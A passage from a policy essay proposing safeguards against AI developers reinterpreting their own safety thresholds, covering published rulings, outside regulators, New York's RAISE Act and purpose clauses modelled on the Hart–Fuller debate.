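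It would be more practical to let developers change the wording but require them, for the next model, to publish a determination under both the old text and the new. This would add only a few pages of writing. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to state plainly whether Opus 4.8 met the old definition, instead of arguing that the change was a clarification. New York requires less. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days, so it could change a threshold and release a model before publishing its reasons.

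A second rule would make developers publish their interpretations as well as their amendments. Anthropic's policy does not require the Responsible Scaling Officer to publish rulings on what the policy means. If OpenAI had published its reading of "in conjunction with" in 2025, before it had a model that the reading would excuse, few people could have called it convenient. Published rulings would also build up into something like case law. Hart observed that courts gradually make a vague standard such as "reasonable care" more definite when they treat their decisions on it as precedents. Some rulings on weapons would have to stay secret, but an outside body could hold sealed and dated copies.

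The most ambitious proposal is to take the decision away from developers, and Anthropic itself favours this in the long run. Until governments set this up, Anthropic suggests that auditors or standards bodies could take on part of this role by agreement.

Its present arrangements fall well short of that. Anthropic chooses its outside reviewers, though a trust that helps oversee the company must approve them. The reviewers may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. These conditions are sensible, but the reviewers only comment. The company also commissions a yearly check on whether it followed its policy, but not on whether its decisions were right.

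Hart described an older way to set criteria. When a legislature can't foresee enough to write exact rules for an industry, it can require something general, such as a "safe system" of work, and have a specialist agency define it after hearing the arguments. This spares companies from guessing what the requirement means and keeps them from deciding it themselves. New York has part of this arrangement. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, which the department could perhaps use to define "materially contribute".

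New York's attorney general will also be able to fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a court may have to decide what a threshold means. The state allows a defence for misleading statements made in good faith only if they were also reasonable, whereas the OLC in 2002 thought an interrogator's honest belief was enough. The fines are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment cut the maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Private citizens can't sue, as is also the case under the torture statute.

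An outside body is no guarantee either. The OLC was outside the CIA, in a different department, and the agency could not overrule it. But both worked for the same President, and the lawyers relied on the agency for nearly all their facts. A regulator that depends on a developer's own test results would be in a similar position, as would an auditor who hopes the developer will renew its contract.

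The last safeguard is a clause about purpose, for cases in which a model passes the test but is still dangerous. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits a 1958 debate in which Lon Fuller told Hart that the language of a rule can never decide a case by itself. Fuller's example was a working army truck that local patriots want to install as a war memorial in a park where vehicles are banned. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to know whether the rule excludes it without asking what the rule is for. Waldron mentions that the two approaches can be combined, as when a numerical speed limit stands alongside a general duty not to drive too fast for the conditions, so that a driver doing 45 in thick fog breaks the law despite being within the limit.

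For the weapons threshold, such a clause might provide that a model also meets it if the model gives novices the kind of help the trial is meant to detect, whatever the trial found. The clause should only be able to add to a developer's duties. OpenAI's best defence for continuing to develop Astra was that it had served the purpose of its promise to halt without halting, and a clause that let developers cite a rule's purpose to justify doing less would restore the discretion that numerical criteria had removed. Even a one-way clause has the drawback that a developer that had paid for a trial of a thousand people, and whose model had scored below the threshold, could still be told that the model met it. An outside body would have to invoke the clause and publish its reasons, because "the kind of help the trial is meant to detect" is about as open to interpretation as "significantly help".
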